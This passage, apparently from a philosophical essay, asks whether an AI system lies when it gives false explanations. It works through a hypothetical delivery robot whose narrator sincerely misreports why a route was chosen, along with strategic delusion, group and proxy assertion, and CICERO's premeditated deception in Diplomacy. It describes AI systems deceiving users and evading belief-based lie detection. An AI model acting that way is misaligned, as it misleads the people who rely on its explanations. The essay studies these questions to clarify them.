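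A lie detector would not catch any of these narrators while they were speaking. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, suggests detectors that compare a system's output with what it internally represents as true, but in a deluded narrator the two agree. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) expects this to become a general problem, because competition between AI systems would favour those that can deceive themselves as well as others.

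### Falsehoods that follow the benefit

Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. Unlike the usual definition, theirs doesn't mention belief, because it is unclear how to ascribe beliefs to many AI systems and because the harm a falsehood does to its audience doesn't depend on whether the system believed it. They contrast such lies with the many false statements GPT-3, an early language model, produced. No process had selected those statements for their effect on people, and most people knew not to trust the model.

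They also suggest a more precise, counterfactual version, which looks at what the speaker would say in many similar situations where the facts were different, or where the speaker or its developer had learned different things beforehand. A falsehood is a lie if, across these situations, the speaker's statements closely follow what would benefit it and hardly follow the facts. The robot's narrator has no salary or reputation to protect, so its "benefit" has to mean something like the reward that leads training to reinforce an answer.

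Suppose pedestrians were decisive in 20 of 100 decisions. The narrator cites pedestrians in 18 of those 20 and in 72 of the other 80, which is 90 per cent of each group. Of its 90 statements about pedestrians, 18 are true, or 20 per cent. A resident who knew these figures would put the chance that pedestrians were decisive at 20 per cent both before and after hearing the narrator.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms has a measure for this, which Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, explain. The information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

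*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂ ( *P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*) )

For the narrator this is log₂ (0.20 / 0.20) = 0, so the report carries no information about whether pedestrians were the reason. A resident who believes it will still be wrong about 72 trips.

These figures show that the narrator's answers don't follow the facts, but not that they depend on what is rewarded. A narrator that had only a map and guessed "pedestrians" whenever the chosen road looked quiet could produce the same figures. Consistent errors in one direction aren't enough evidence either. GPT-4 repeatedly assumed that simulated rescue agents were hurrying to rescue people, although it had no apparent benefit from giving that answer. And because "pedestrians" was the rewarded answer on all 100 trips, those trips can't show what the narrator would have said if another answer had earned a higher reward.

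### Changing the reward

To find out, the developers could train three copies of the narrator from the same starting point, changing only the reward. All three could open the cost table. The developers would then ask each copy about the same 100 decisions. These results are invented too.

| What training rewards | Cites pedestrians when they were decisive (20 trips) | Cites pedestrians when they were not (80 trips) |
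|---|---|---|
| Answers that sound considerate | 18 | 72 |
| Answers about saving money | 2 | 8 |
| Answers that match the cost table | 19 | 4 |

The facts are the same in every row, but the share of answers citing pedestrians falls from 90 to 10 per cent when savings become the rewarded topic, which is good evidence that the reward determines the answer. The copy trained on the cost table shows that a narrator of this design can learn to read it, so lack of ability doesn't explain the other copies' errors. If all three copies had cited pedestrians 18 and 72 times, the likely explanation would have been poor access or poor skill.

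The developers should also test the version of the narrator from before any of this training. If it already cited pedestrians 90 per cent of the time, rewarding considerate answers did not create the error, though those rewards may have kept later training from removing it.

Other writers distinguish strategy from error in a similar way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, calls deception strategic when the tendency to deceive is sensitive to particular rewards, incentives or instructions. It suggests that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name for the rest. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, treats a made-up answer that happens to help the system as an ordinary error unless the benefit is reproducible and comes from optimisation, so a single such answer is weak evidence of deception.

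The developers could also test whether the narrator is deluded or insincere by asking each of the three copies to predict the robot's routes under changed conditions. If the considerate copy predicts the routes that a pedestrian-avoiding planner would take, the reward has changed what the copy believes, which is strategic delusion. If it predicts the routes correctly but still tells residents that the planner avoids pedestrians, the reward has changed only what it says, and the copy is lying in the ordinary sense. Under Evans and colleagues' definition, the copy would be lying in either case.

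### Deception without intention

Biologists have long needed a concept of deception that applies to animals without intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte think this is clearly deception, although the fireflies surely lack complex beliefs and intentions.

Some AI researchers have borrowed the idea. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts its definition of deception from work on animal signals because that definition doesn't require researchers to ascribe intentions to an AI system, which is difficult. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes a similar approach. *Alignment of Language Agents* also requires that the signaller benefit, because otherwise every mistake that caused a false belief would count as deception.

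Artiga and Paternotte think deception shouldn't be defined by whether it benefits the deceiver, because people sometimes tell white lies that slightly harm themselves and help someone else. They propose that something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it succeeds, where a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. By this definition, a capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator isn't deceiving the others. Such calls exist because they have often enough carried information about real predators.

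A narrator that learned from correct labels and sometimes misreads the cost table is like the mistaken monkey. To classify the narrator that learned to sound considerate, we would have to know why graders rewarded the sentence about pedestrians. If they rewarded it because it convinced them that the robot had been looking after people, their false belief helps to explain why the narrator still says it, and the sentence may well have the function of misinforming. If they only liked its friendly tone, their false belief is a side effect, like the noise of the heart. Changing the reward doesn't distinguish these cases, so the developers would also have to tell some graders the planner's real reason and see whether they still preferred the sentence.

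This account also fits the 100 decisions better than Skyrms's does. For Skyrms, a deceptive signal must carry misinformation, which means it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of something true. The narrator's sentence does not change the probability that pedestrians were decisive, so on that question it carries no misinformation and cannot be deceptive. That seems wrong if residents believe the sentence. Artiga and Paternotte require only that the signal have the function of producing misinformation in the receiver, and they leave open how to define misinformation. If an ordinary false belief counts, a resident who believes the sentence is misinformed.

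Functional theories may still be too broad. Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that some, Skyrms's in particular, count perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. A related difficulty arises whenever one signal covers two situations. Suppose residents want one-word answers, and the narrator says "battery" both for trips that save charge and for trips that spare the battery from heat. On a hot day, the word also makes the wrong reason, saving charge, seem more likely to the residents, but they have accepted that in exchange for brevity, and nobody is exploiting them.

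### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

The idea of strategic delusion resembles a hypothesis about human self-deception. In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that if animals evolve to spot deception, selection should also favour some self-deception, because deceivers who are unaware of their motives are less likely to give them away. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops this idea and adds that self-deceivers also avoid the mental effort of maintaining a lie and may face less retribution if others discover the truth.

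The narrator has a version of each of these three advantages. A check on its beliefs would find no mismatch with its answer, it would have no second account to keep consistent, and developers who discovered the false answer would probably treat it as a mistake.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, finds the hypothesis convincing when there is an audience to fool, but thinks psychologists apply it too freely. An inaccurate thermostat, for example, isn't deceiving itself. He argues that self-deception requires two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one inaccurate, and that the part of the system holding the accurate representation must control what the other part receives. By this standard, a narrator whose training left it with only the belief about pedestrians is biased rather than self-deceived. *A Functional Analysis of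 Self-Deception* instead requires that the behaviour that misleads the self have the function of doing so, which means self-deception can be unintended but not accidental. A narrator that had learned to leave the cost table closed, because opening it tended to spoil a rewarded answer, might meet this condition.

Pinker also explains that false beliefs are usually a poor way to improve behaviour, because they damage every other decision that depends on them. Someone who always dresses too warmly could reset their thermometer to show a higher temperature, but it would then read 35°F when the temperature was 30°F, and they would leave their potted plants out to freeze. They would do better to change their rule for when to put on a sweater.

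This suggests that strategic delusion is most likely when the narrator only talks to residents, because a false belief about pedestrians would lower its reward if it also helped engineers predict routes. But Pinker points out that when a single decision uses a piece of information, a system can go straight from stimulus to response without representing the information separately. A narrator that only reassures residents might therefore say "pedestrians" out of habit, without having any belief about the planner.

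Experiments on people give the hypothesis some support. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) rewarded some participants for judging their own test performance accurately and others for convincing a group that they had done well. Participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they also searched in ways more likely to bring good news. This resembles the experiment with the three copies of the narrator, because changing the reward changed what people believed and not just what they said. There was only suggestive evidence that their extra confidence made them more persuasive.

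*Deception and self-deception*, by Schwardmann and van der Weele, describes two experiments with 688 participants in total that support both parts of the hypothesis. Their summary, *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, reports that people became more confident when they could profit from persuading others, and that higher confidence helped them persuade.

Similar effects occur outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random, and found that debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted after an hour of hearing arguments and with a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. If the debaters had only been pretending to agree with their side, the extra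 money should have given them a reason to stop.

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, provide weaker evidence from a study of 73 students. At the end of a first tutorial, they asked students to predict their own and each other's grades, and paid them for each exact prediction. Students who overrated themselves also tended to be overrated by their peers, with a correlation of 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks after allowing for actual performance. The link was still there six weeks later. But a talkative manner could produce both kinds of overrating. Students who underrated themselves also received low ratings from others, which is odd if self-deception exists to impress people. The study measured self-deception as the gap between a student's predicted and actual grade, so it can't distinguish a student who holds Pinker's two representations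 from one who is simply mistaken.

Language models may have less need for self-deception than people. *Evolving Deception* (2026) examined the written reflections of language-model agents that changed their strategies over repeated competitions. Even when nothing steered them towards deception, Gemini explicitly decided to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. These agents mostly planned their deception openly, so they had little to gain from believing their own false claims. A penalty on insincere reflections might favour agents that did believe them.

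### Whether every self-serving bias is a lie

People often make false statements that benefit them and that they believe. Drivers blame the other driver for a crash, and co-authors overestimate their share of the work. If a lie is any falsehood that benefits the speaker, all of these people are liars, and the word no longer distinguishes sincere error from deliberate deception.

Evans and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that self-serving biases are weak versions of what they describe, and they don't want to call all such cases lying. They reply that selection comes in degrees, and that AI systems may show the same tendency much more strongly.

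Suppose another narrator cites pedestrians in 19 of the 20 trips where they were decisive and in 16 of the other 80. It is clearly biased, because 16 of its 17 errors make the planner seem more considerate. But 19 of its 35 statements about pedestrians are true, so hearing one should raise a resident's estimate of the chance that pedestrians were decisive from 20 to 54 per cent. This narrator's answers still depend on what happened, as a vain driver's account of an accident usually does, unlike those of the narrator that cites pedestrians 90 per cent of the time whether or not they were decisive.

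The reply works for most everyday bias, but it sets no threshold for how strong the selection must be, and some people have biases as extreme as the narrator's. A man who sincerely blames the other driver after every accident, whatever happened, would meet the counterfactual test. Few people would call him a liar, and Evans and colleagues avoid doing so only because they reserve the definition for AI systems. It is better to treat "lie" here as a technical term for a falsehood that needs urgent correction than as a discovery about what lying is.

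### An instrument of deception

On the opposing view, a deluded narrator can be used to deceive people without being dishonest itself. If a company that sells a useless remedy interviews a hundred people and hires the three who believe in it, those three will reliably make false claims that help sell it, without lying. Training can likewise select a narrator that believes its own false reports.

Definitions of deception that refer to belief support this view. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) counts one agent as deceiving another only if the first does not share the belief that the second has formed. A deluded narrator does not meet this condition because it shares the resident's mistake. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies false outputs, and it counts agreement with a user as strategic deception only if the model's internal representations indicate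 that the user is wrong.

The opposing view is right about a narrator whose false beliefs came from training or a developer. Its statements match its beliefs, and it did not cause the mismatch between those beliefs and the planner. "Selected falsehood" is a better description of its report than "lie", and the developers have just as much reason to correct it as they would a lie. A human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give, can also produce selected falsehoods, but it need not believe them.

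By contrast, the narrator that rewrites its own notes does deceive the resident, by the usual definition. When it deletes the cost table, it still believes that battery decided the trip, and it acts in order to give the resident a belief it considers false. It will be sincere by the time the resident hears the answer, like a suspect who takes a drug to forget a crime before a lie-detector test. A check on its beliefs during the conversation would therefore find nothing, but a record of the changes to its notes would reveal the deception.

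## Whose statement it is: the narrator's, the whole system's or the developer's

A narrator that believes its own false report may be sincere, but it is only one part of the delivery robot. A resident who asks "Why did you go that way?" is asking the whole robot, including the planner, which had already computed the battery use that determined the route.

The narrator could reply "The planner chose Route B because of pedestrians" or "I chose Route B because of pedestrians." In the third-person version, the narrator reports what another component did. The first-person version is harder to classify, because the narrator did not choose the route. If "I" means the narrator, the sentence is false whatever reason it gives. Residents are more likely to take "I" to mean the robot, in which case the narrator is speaking for the whole system, including the planner.

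| What the narrator says | Whose decision it describes | Whose belief makes it sincere |
|---|---|---|
| "The planner chose Route B because..." | The planner's | The narrator's |
| "I chose Route B because...", where "I" is the narrator | The narrator's, though it made none | The narrator's |
| "I chose Route B because...", where "I" is the robot | The whole system's | The whole system's, if it has beliefs |

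### Speaking for someone else

People often speak for others. In March 2017, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of having tapped his phones, and Obama denied it through a spokesman, Kevin Lewis. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* calls Obama the principal and Lewis the proxy, and compares the arrangement to a power of attorney. If you authorise someone to sign the sale papers for your house, you have sold the house when she signs.

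Ludwig thinks that a spokesperson can speak for her principal only because people accept that she can, much as any object can serve as a rook in chess if both players treat it as one. The principal has to authorise her, and the audience has to understand the practice and know that she is authorised. Her words then commit him as if he had spoken himself. The audience may rely on him to believe what she said and act accordingly, and may call him to account if he doesn't.

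The principal need not do anything while his spokesperson speaks, and may even be asleep or dead. He did his part earlier, when he appointed her and told her what to say.

Unlike an ordinary assertion, a proxy assertion is sincere if the principal believes it, even if the speaker doesn't. Ludwig mentions a spokesman for Richard Nixon who denied that a decision had ever come before the president. The spokesman may well have thought this was false. If it was, Nixon was the one who knowingly spread a falsehood, because nobody expects a spokesman to believe what he says for someone else or to have evidence for it. He only has to believe that he is saying what his principal wants to say through him.

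Lewis's statement referred to "Barack Obama", not "I". If he had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", people would have thought he meant himself. A spokesperson's words take their meaning from her own situation, which Ludwig regards as an important difference between a spokesperson and a tape recording. A narrator that says "I chose Route B" for the whole robot doesn't follow this convention. Residents also can't tell that there is a separate narrator, so they don't know that one component may have misunderstood another.

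### Spokespersons who choose their own words

Lewis read out a prepared statement, but many spokespersons have to answer questions that their principals did not foresee, so the principals can't have intended the exact words. Ludwig therefore attributes the gist to the principal and the details to the spokesperson. In 2015, Marie Harf of the US State Department said in an interview that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State. A journalist could fairly report that the administration claimed to have a plan in stages, but not that the administration claimed Harf thought there were stages.

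A principal who lets a spokesperson choose her own words is responsible for explaining his views to her. The narrator composes all of the robot's answers, so the robot's developer has a similar responsibility. If the developer has the planner's cost table but gives the narrator only a map, the narrator has to guess the planner's reasons.

Marsili, in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, mentions the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the animator, who produces an utterance, the author, who chooses its words, and the principal, who is responsible for it. The narrator is both animator and author, so it is easy to forget that there may also be a principal.

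A principal can disown statements that exceed the spokesperson's authority, or details more specific than anything the principal intended. In 2017 the White House spokesman Sean Spicer said that Hitler had not used chemical weapons, and nobody took this to be the Trump administration's position. The robot's developer could disown an odd turn of phrase, but it would have more trouble disowning the reason given, "pedestrians". That reason is the gist of the answer, because the resident asked for a reason and the developer installed the narrator to give reasons.

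Spokespersons can also leave it unclear whether they are speaking for themselves or for their principals. When an interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders whether Trump believed Obama's denial, she said that she was "not buying" it, but also that she could not speak for the president. Ludwig thinks such switching lets viewers assume they have heard the official position while leaving the principal free to deny it. Similarly, if a narrator says "I think it was avoiding pedestrians", the robot's developer could later deny that this was the official explanation.

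### The argument from the uninformed spokesperson

Evans and colleagues suggest that a company can lie through a spokesperson who believes what she says. They describe the case in only two sentences, but their conclusion depends on several premises.

1. The company has authorised the spokesperson to speak for it on the subject.
2. What she says about it is therefore the company's statement.
3. Other staff know that the statement is false.
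4. What those staff know counts as what the company believes.
5. So the company states something that it believes is false.
6. A company that does this lies, at least if it intends to deceive people.
7. So the company can lie although the spokesperson believes every word.

Evans and colleagues expect some future AI systems to resemble this company, with many parts and no clear boundaries between them. Such a system could produce a falsehood even though no identifiable agent within it had said anything it didn't believe. The falsehood would then not violate a rule that requires only honesty.

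Suppose the robot's planner logs the factor whose removal would have changed its choice. For this trip, it logged "battery". The narrator has not seen the log and sincerely says the factor was "pedestrians".

| Step | The company | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | It authorised the spokesperson. | Someone authorised the narrator to speak for the system. |
| Statement | Her words are the company's statement. | "Pedestrians" is the system's statement. |
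| Knowledge | Other staff know that it is false. | The log reads "battery". |
| Belief | What they know is what the company believes. | What the log contains is what the system believes. |
| Result | The company states what it believes is false. | The system states what it believes is false. |

### Whether the log amounts to a belief

Unlike the company's staff, who have beliefs, the planner has only scores. Its prediction that Route A would use more battery might count as a belief about the roads, if treating it as one helps people predict what the robot will do. But for the argument to work, the planner must have a belief about why it selected Route B. It can add up penalties and take the lower total without representing its reasons, and an engineer's program might add the word "battery" to the log afterwards.

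Marsili's account loosens the requirement of belief. In one of his examples, members of the US National Security Council think Iraq probably doesn't have weapons of mass destruction, but they state flatly that it does. Marsili counts this as a group lie because the council is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. His account would help with a planner that assigned probabilities to explanations of its own choices, but the robot's planner doesn't do this. Its battery scores of 9 and 3 are penalties, not degrees of confidence.

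Hormio (2022) gives a better reply in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, arguing that a group can know something that none of its current members has in mind. The knowledge may exist only in files, as long as the members who deal with the matter can access them. It must also be attached to the relevant roles and lines of communication. A choir of 50, for instance, can know its provisional autumn dates even if only the three members who book concerts know them.

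On this view, the log matters because people can use it. If the company's maintenance engineers are supposed to consult it, the company knows that the robot made the trip because of its battery, even if nobody has opened the file yet. The company probably doesn't know this if the log is stored on a chip in the robot that nobody is responsible for checking. It is therefore easier to show that the company has the required belief than that the robot does.

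### Whether the parts form an agent

A planner and a narrator may not form a single believer just because they share a casing. Ludwig denies that even organised groups are agents in their own right, although he thinks they can make sincere statements. His example is a chess club that will meet at the library on Friday nights if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. The members vote on each condition separately.

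| | One third of members | Another third | Another third | The club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central location | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convenient time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adequate facilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three conditions met | No | No | No | Yes |

Each condition gets two thirds of the votes, so the club officially accepts that the library meets all three, though none of its members thinks that it does. Ludwig says the club is still sincere when it announces this, because its members are jointly committed to acting on it.

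Hormio would call this a position the club has taken, but not a belief. She thinks a group believes something only if a significant proportion of the members responsible for the matter believe it, or believe something close enough to accept it. If outside rules force a committee to hire a candidate none of its members thinks is best, the committee has decided to hire him but does not believe he is the best.

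Lackey also ties a group's beliefs to those of its members. According to Dunn's review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups*, she requires that a significant percentage of the responsible members hold the belief and that their combined reasons for it be coherent. Her main argument is that if agreeing to accept a claim were enough for a group to believe it, any group could avoid lying by first agreeing to accept whatever it wanted to say. Oxford University Press's *Group belief* gives a version in which the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris know that smoking is dangerous but agree that the company's official position is that it isn't. If that agreement were enough for the company to believe the claim, its advertisements would be sincere.

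Dunn accepts this argument against belief by agreement but doesn't think it rules out belief by vote. If a club's charter fixes the voting rule and members vote for what they really think, nobody can choose the result to suit an announcement.

The chess club example shows that a system's reasons may not be found in any one of its components. Suppose a planner takes a road only if it is dry, clear and wide enough, and three predictors vote on each condition. The planner could accept a road that none of the predictors rated as meeting all three conditions. "The system judged the road dry, clear and wide enough" would still be an accurate account of how it decided. The sentence about pedestrians cannot be defended this way, because the planner's procedure did not produce that reason.

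We can also apply Ludwig's test of sincerity to the robot without first deciding whether it has beliefs. If the system were committed to acting on what its narrator says, the planner would treat avoiding pedestrians as settled when it chose its next route. But on the busy day the robot takes Route B, where the pedestrian cost is higher. This shows that residents can't rely on the narrator's statement, but it doesn't show that the robot is insincere in Ludwig's sense. Unless engineers connect them, the robot's narrator and planner can't commit themselves to a policy together as members of a chess club can.

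### Whether anyone authorised the narrator

The planner can't authorise anyone to speak for it, so if proxy assertion requires authorisation, the narrator can't be the planner's spokesperson.

The company that runs the robot, however, can authorise it. If a resident gave an unrelated chatbot a public record of the robot's trips and asked it to explain them, the answer would be outside commentary and would not commit the company to anything. The company's own narrator is different because the company put it on the robot to answer such questions, and residents can see that.

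Marsili points out that authority to speak for someone can depend on more than the subject. A lawyer may be allowed to speak for a company only at weekends, or a police officer only in uniform. A company could authorise its narrator to announce delivery times but not to explain routes. An answer about pedestrians would then exceed the narrator's authority. But if the company told nobody about this limit and let the narrator answer such questions, residents would reasonably assume it was authorised to do so.

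The argument is therefore strongest when it treats the company as the principal. The company states through its narrator that pedestrians were the reason for the route, while its engineers have a log that records the battery as the reason. This is very close to the original case, except that a machine replaces the spokesperson.

### When a group says what it does not believe

Even if the company has stated something it believes is false, it may not have lied, because Lackey's definition of a group lie, which Hormio quotes, also requires that the group intend to be deceptive. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) uses an uninformed spokesperson to show why this requirement causes trouble. A reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its opioid pill is safe once the coating is crushed. She has the authority to answer but doesn't know what the company thinks, so she guesses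 that the pill is safe. Most of the directors believe it isn't, because of confidential tests she couldn't have known about.

On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it doesn't believe. But the directors didn't know the spokesperson was going to say it, so they can't have intended to deceive anyone by it. On any theory that requires some of a group's members to have intentions about the statement, the company did not lie.

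Hyska then adds an executive who deliberately kept the spokesperson uninformed, so that nobody could say the company had intended to deceive the public. This looks like the kind of evasion Lackey wants to prevent. To count it as a lie, Lackey would need a theory on which a group can intend something that hardly any of its members know about. But she allows a group to differ this much from its members only in things that people can authorise others to do for them, such as speaking. Hyska argues that people can't authorise others to intend for them.

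Marsili avoids this problem because he doesn't think lying requires an intention to deceive, whether the speaker is a person or a group. His definition seems to make the drug company a liar even without the scheming executive. That is harsh if the spokesperson guessed wrong once, and Marsili accepts that his definition may need refining for cases where a speaker is wrong about what it believes.

Hormio holds that an honest group statement can't conflict with what the group knows unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change. In 2019 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years. Hormio considers this a lie by the agency, even if its head believed it. To distinguish lies from honest mistakes, she asks how far the statement departs from what the group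 knew and how often the group repeats it.

This approach is the most useful for the robot because both things can be checked. If the narrator answers "pedestrians" on its first day, the company may have made an honest mistake. If it gives the same answer for six months while engineers log "battery", the company has much less excuse. But repetition alone doesn't prove the company is lying. If the engineers never see the narrator's answers and the publicity staff never see the logs, the more likely fault is that nobody compares them.

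### CICERO

In 2022, Meta's researchers described the design of CICERO in the journal *Science*. The system combined a planner with a language model that wrote its messages to other players. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, can break their promises, and reveal their moves at the same time. In 40 online games against people, CICERO scored more than twice the human average.

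1. The planner predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and chose moves for CICERO.
2. It passed the dialogue model an "intent", consisting of the moves it planned for itself that turn and moves for the player receiving the message.
3. The dialogue model, which had learned from human games, wrote a message to fit the intent. Filters removed messages that made no sense, did not fit the intent or would probably weaken CICERO's position.
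4. The planner reconsidered its moves as replies came in, and could change them before the turn ended.

The dialogue model received the planner's current moves, so it had better access to the plan than a narrator with only a map. The researchers said they had aimed for dialogue that was largely honest and helpful to the other players. One of them said publicly that CICERO never intentionally backstabbed anyone, because its messages matched its plans at the time, but that it sometimes changed those plans.

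Park and colleagues dispute this in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England trusted it. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. A change of mind can't explain it, because CICERO had already agreed the move with Germany when it reassured England.

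The design allows this because an intent specifies moves for the current turn and needn't settle what CICERO would do if someone attacked England later. The dialogue model could fill the gap with the kind of reassurance that people give in Diplomacy, where they often lie. If so, the dialogue model may have had no belief about whether the planner would keep the promise, and the planner may not have represented the promise, but the whole system still told two players incompatible things.

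Changes of plan are also a problem. A promise usually expresses an intention to keep it, and Marsili argues that someone who promises without that intention is insincere, whatever they predict will happen. "I will support you" may match the planner's moves when CICERO sends it, but if the planner ignores promises when it revises its moves, the sentence is only a forecast. "I currently plan to support you" would be more honest, though less useful in a negotiation.

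CICERO also explained itself in the first person. In another game that Park and colleagues describe, it played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to turn on it. The dialogue model received the planned moves but not the planner's reasons for them. The answer may have been right, but the model was in much the same position as a robot's narrator that is given the route without the costs.

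Wongkamjan and colleagues measured CICERO's communication more systematically in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), in two dozen games with human players. CICERO consistently outplayed people but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them, so it seems to have won mainly through strategy. This makes it doubtful that skilful deception explains CICERO's success, but it doesn't show that CICERO was honest. Comparing its promises with its later moves, one possible way to measure deception, also can't show whether a broken promise was false from the start or the planner abandoned it later.

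### Who answers for the narrator

Evans and colleagues name three possible sources of an AI system's falsehoods: developers who build it badly, people who instruct it to be less than truthful, and outsiders who supply misleading information. The manufacturer of the delivery robot would be responsible if it let the narrator explain routes with only a map to go on. The delivery company would be responsible if it instructed the narrator to mention pedestrians whenever it could. If an outsider's convincing but false note misled the narrator, there may have been no negligence, and Evans and colleagues would not penalise anyone for the falsehood.

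Their standard of truthfulness also doesn't require deciding whether the robot lied. They think a company that built most of a system could be held accountable for a falsehood that the system as a whole could clearly have avoided. The delivery robot could have avoided this one, because the right answer was in its log.

A developer may have ordinary reasons to keep the log from the narrator, such as cost or the protection of trade secrets. In that case, the developer can tell the narrator to say that it can't see the planner's reasons. Withholding the log because a narrator that had read it would stop saying "pedestrians" is much more serious. A developer that does this resembles Hyska's executive. Withholding the log and letting the narrator guess may be enough, without training it to hold a false belief as in strategic delusion. Whether or not the company has told a group lie, the people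 who arranged this have deceived residents in the ordinary sense.

Internal records would be the best evidence of such a plan. Giving the company's engineers a different narrator that could read the log would also be suspicious, although the company might have done so only to protect trade secrets.

A developer could also mislead residents by restricting the narrator to statements that are true but leave a false impression, such as "Route B carries less risk to pedestrians". When a group makes such a statement, Marsili classes it as misleading rather than lying.

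Companies can place blame where it suits them. Hyska recalls two of Lackey's examples. Volkswagen blamed its emissions cheating on "a couple of software engineers", while National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted all the blame as a company and denied that any employee deserved it. A developer could blame the narrator as Volkswagen blamed its engineers, by saying that the language model made a mistake. If the developer's managers had decided what the model could see, their decision would explain how the false sentence came about but would not excuse them.

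Butlin and Viebahn doubt that current language models can make assertions of their own, but they note that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions on their behalf. The company would then be making a statement about its robot through the narrator, even if the narrator could not assert anything itself.

Ludwig's spokespersons are agents who mean what they say and understand their role, so the narrator doesn't quite fit his account. But he notes that things without agency, such as banknotes, can have a social function because people accept that they do. The narrator's output could commit the company in a similar way if the company offers it as an official explanation and residents accept it as one.

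*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that holding owners responsible doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without treating the chatbots as responsible for what they say. It argues that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. The objection may well be right about how conversations feel. A resident who hears a wrong answer will challenge the narrator, not the company's directors, and may get a correction from it. But the narrator can't give itself access to the log or compensate anyone, so the company is still responsible for both.

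Treating the company as the speaker is also difficult because its narrator may explain thousands of trips that no employee has examined. For most of these trips, the company may have no belief about the reason that could make its statement sincere or insincere. Marsili discusses an oil company whose managers announce that a chemical is safe without knowing or checking whether it is, and he calls this bullshit rather than lying. A company that lets its narrator explain every trip from a map is doing something similar, even if the narrator believes each explanation.

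If someone responsible at the company reads the narrator's answer next to the log and the company then leaves "pedestrians" uncorrected, it can no longer say that only its narrator believed the wrong reason and that nobody else had noticed. Ludwig suggests that when a principal knows what a spokesperson has said and has had a chance to disown it, people may often take the principal's silence as endorsement.
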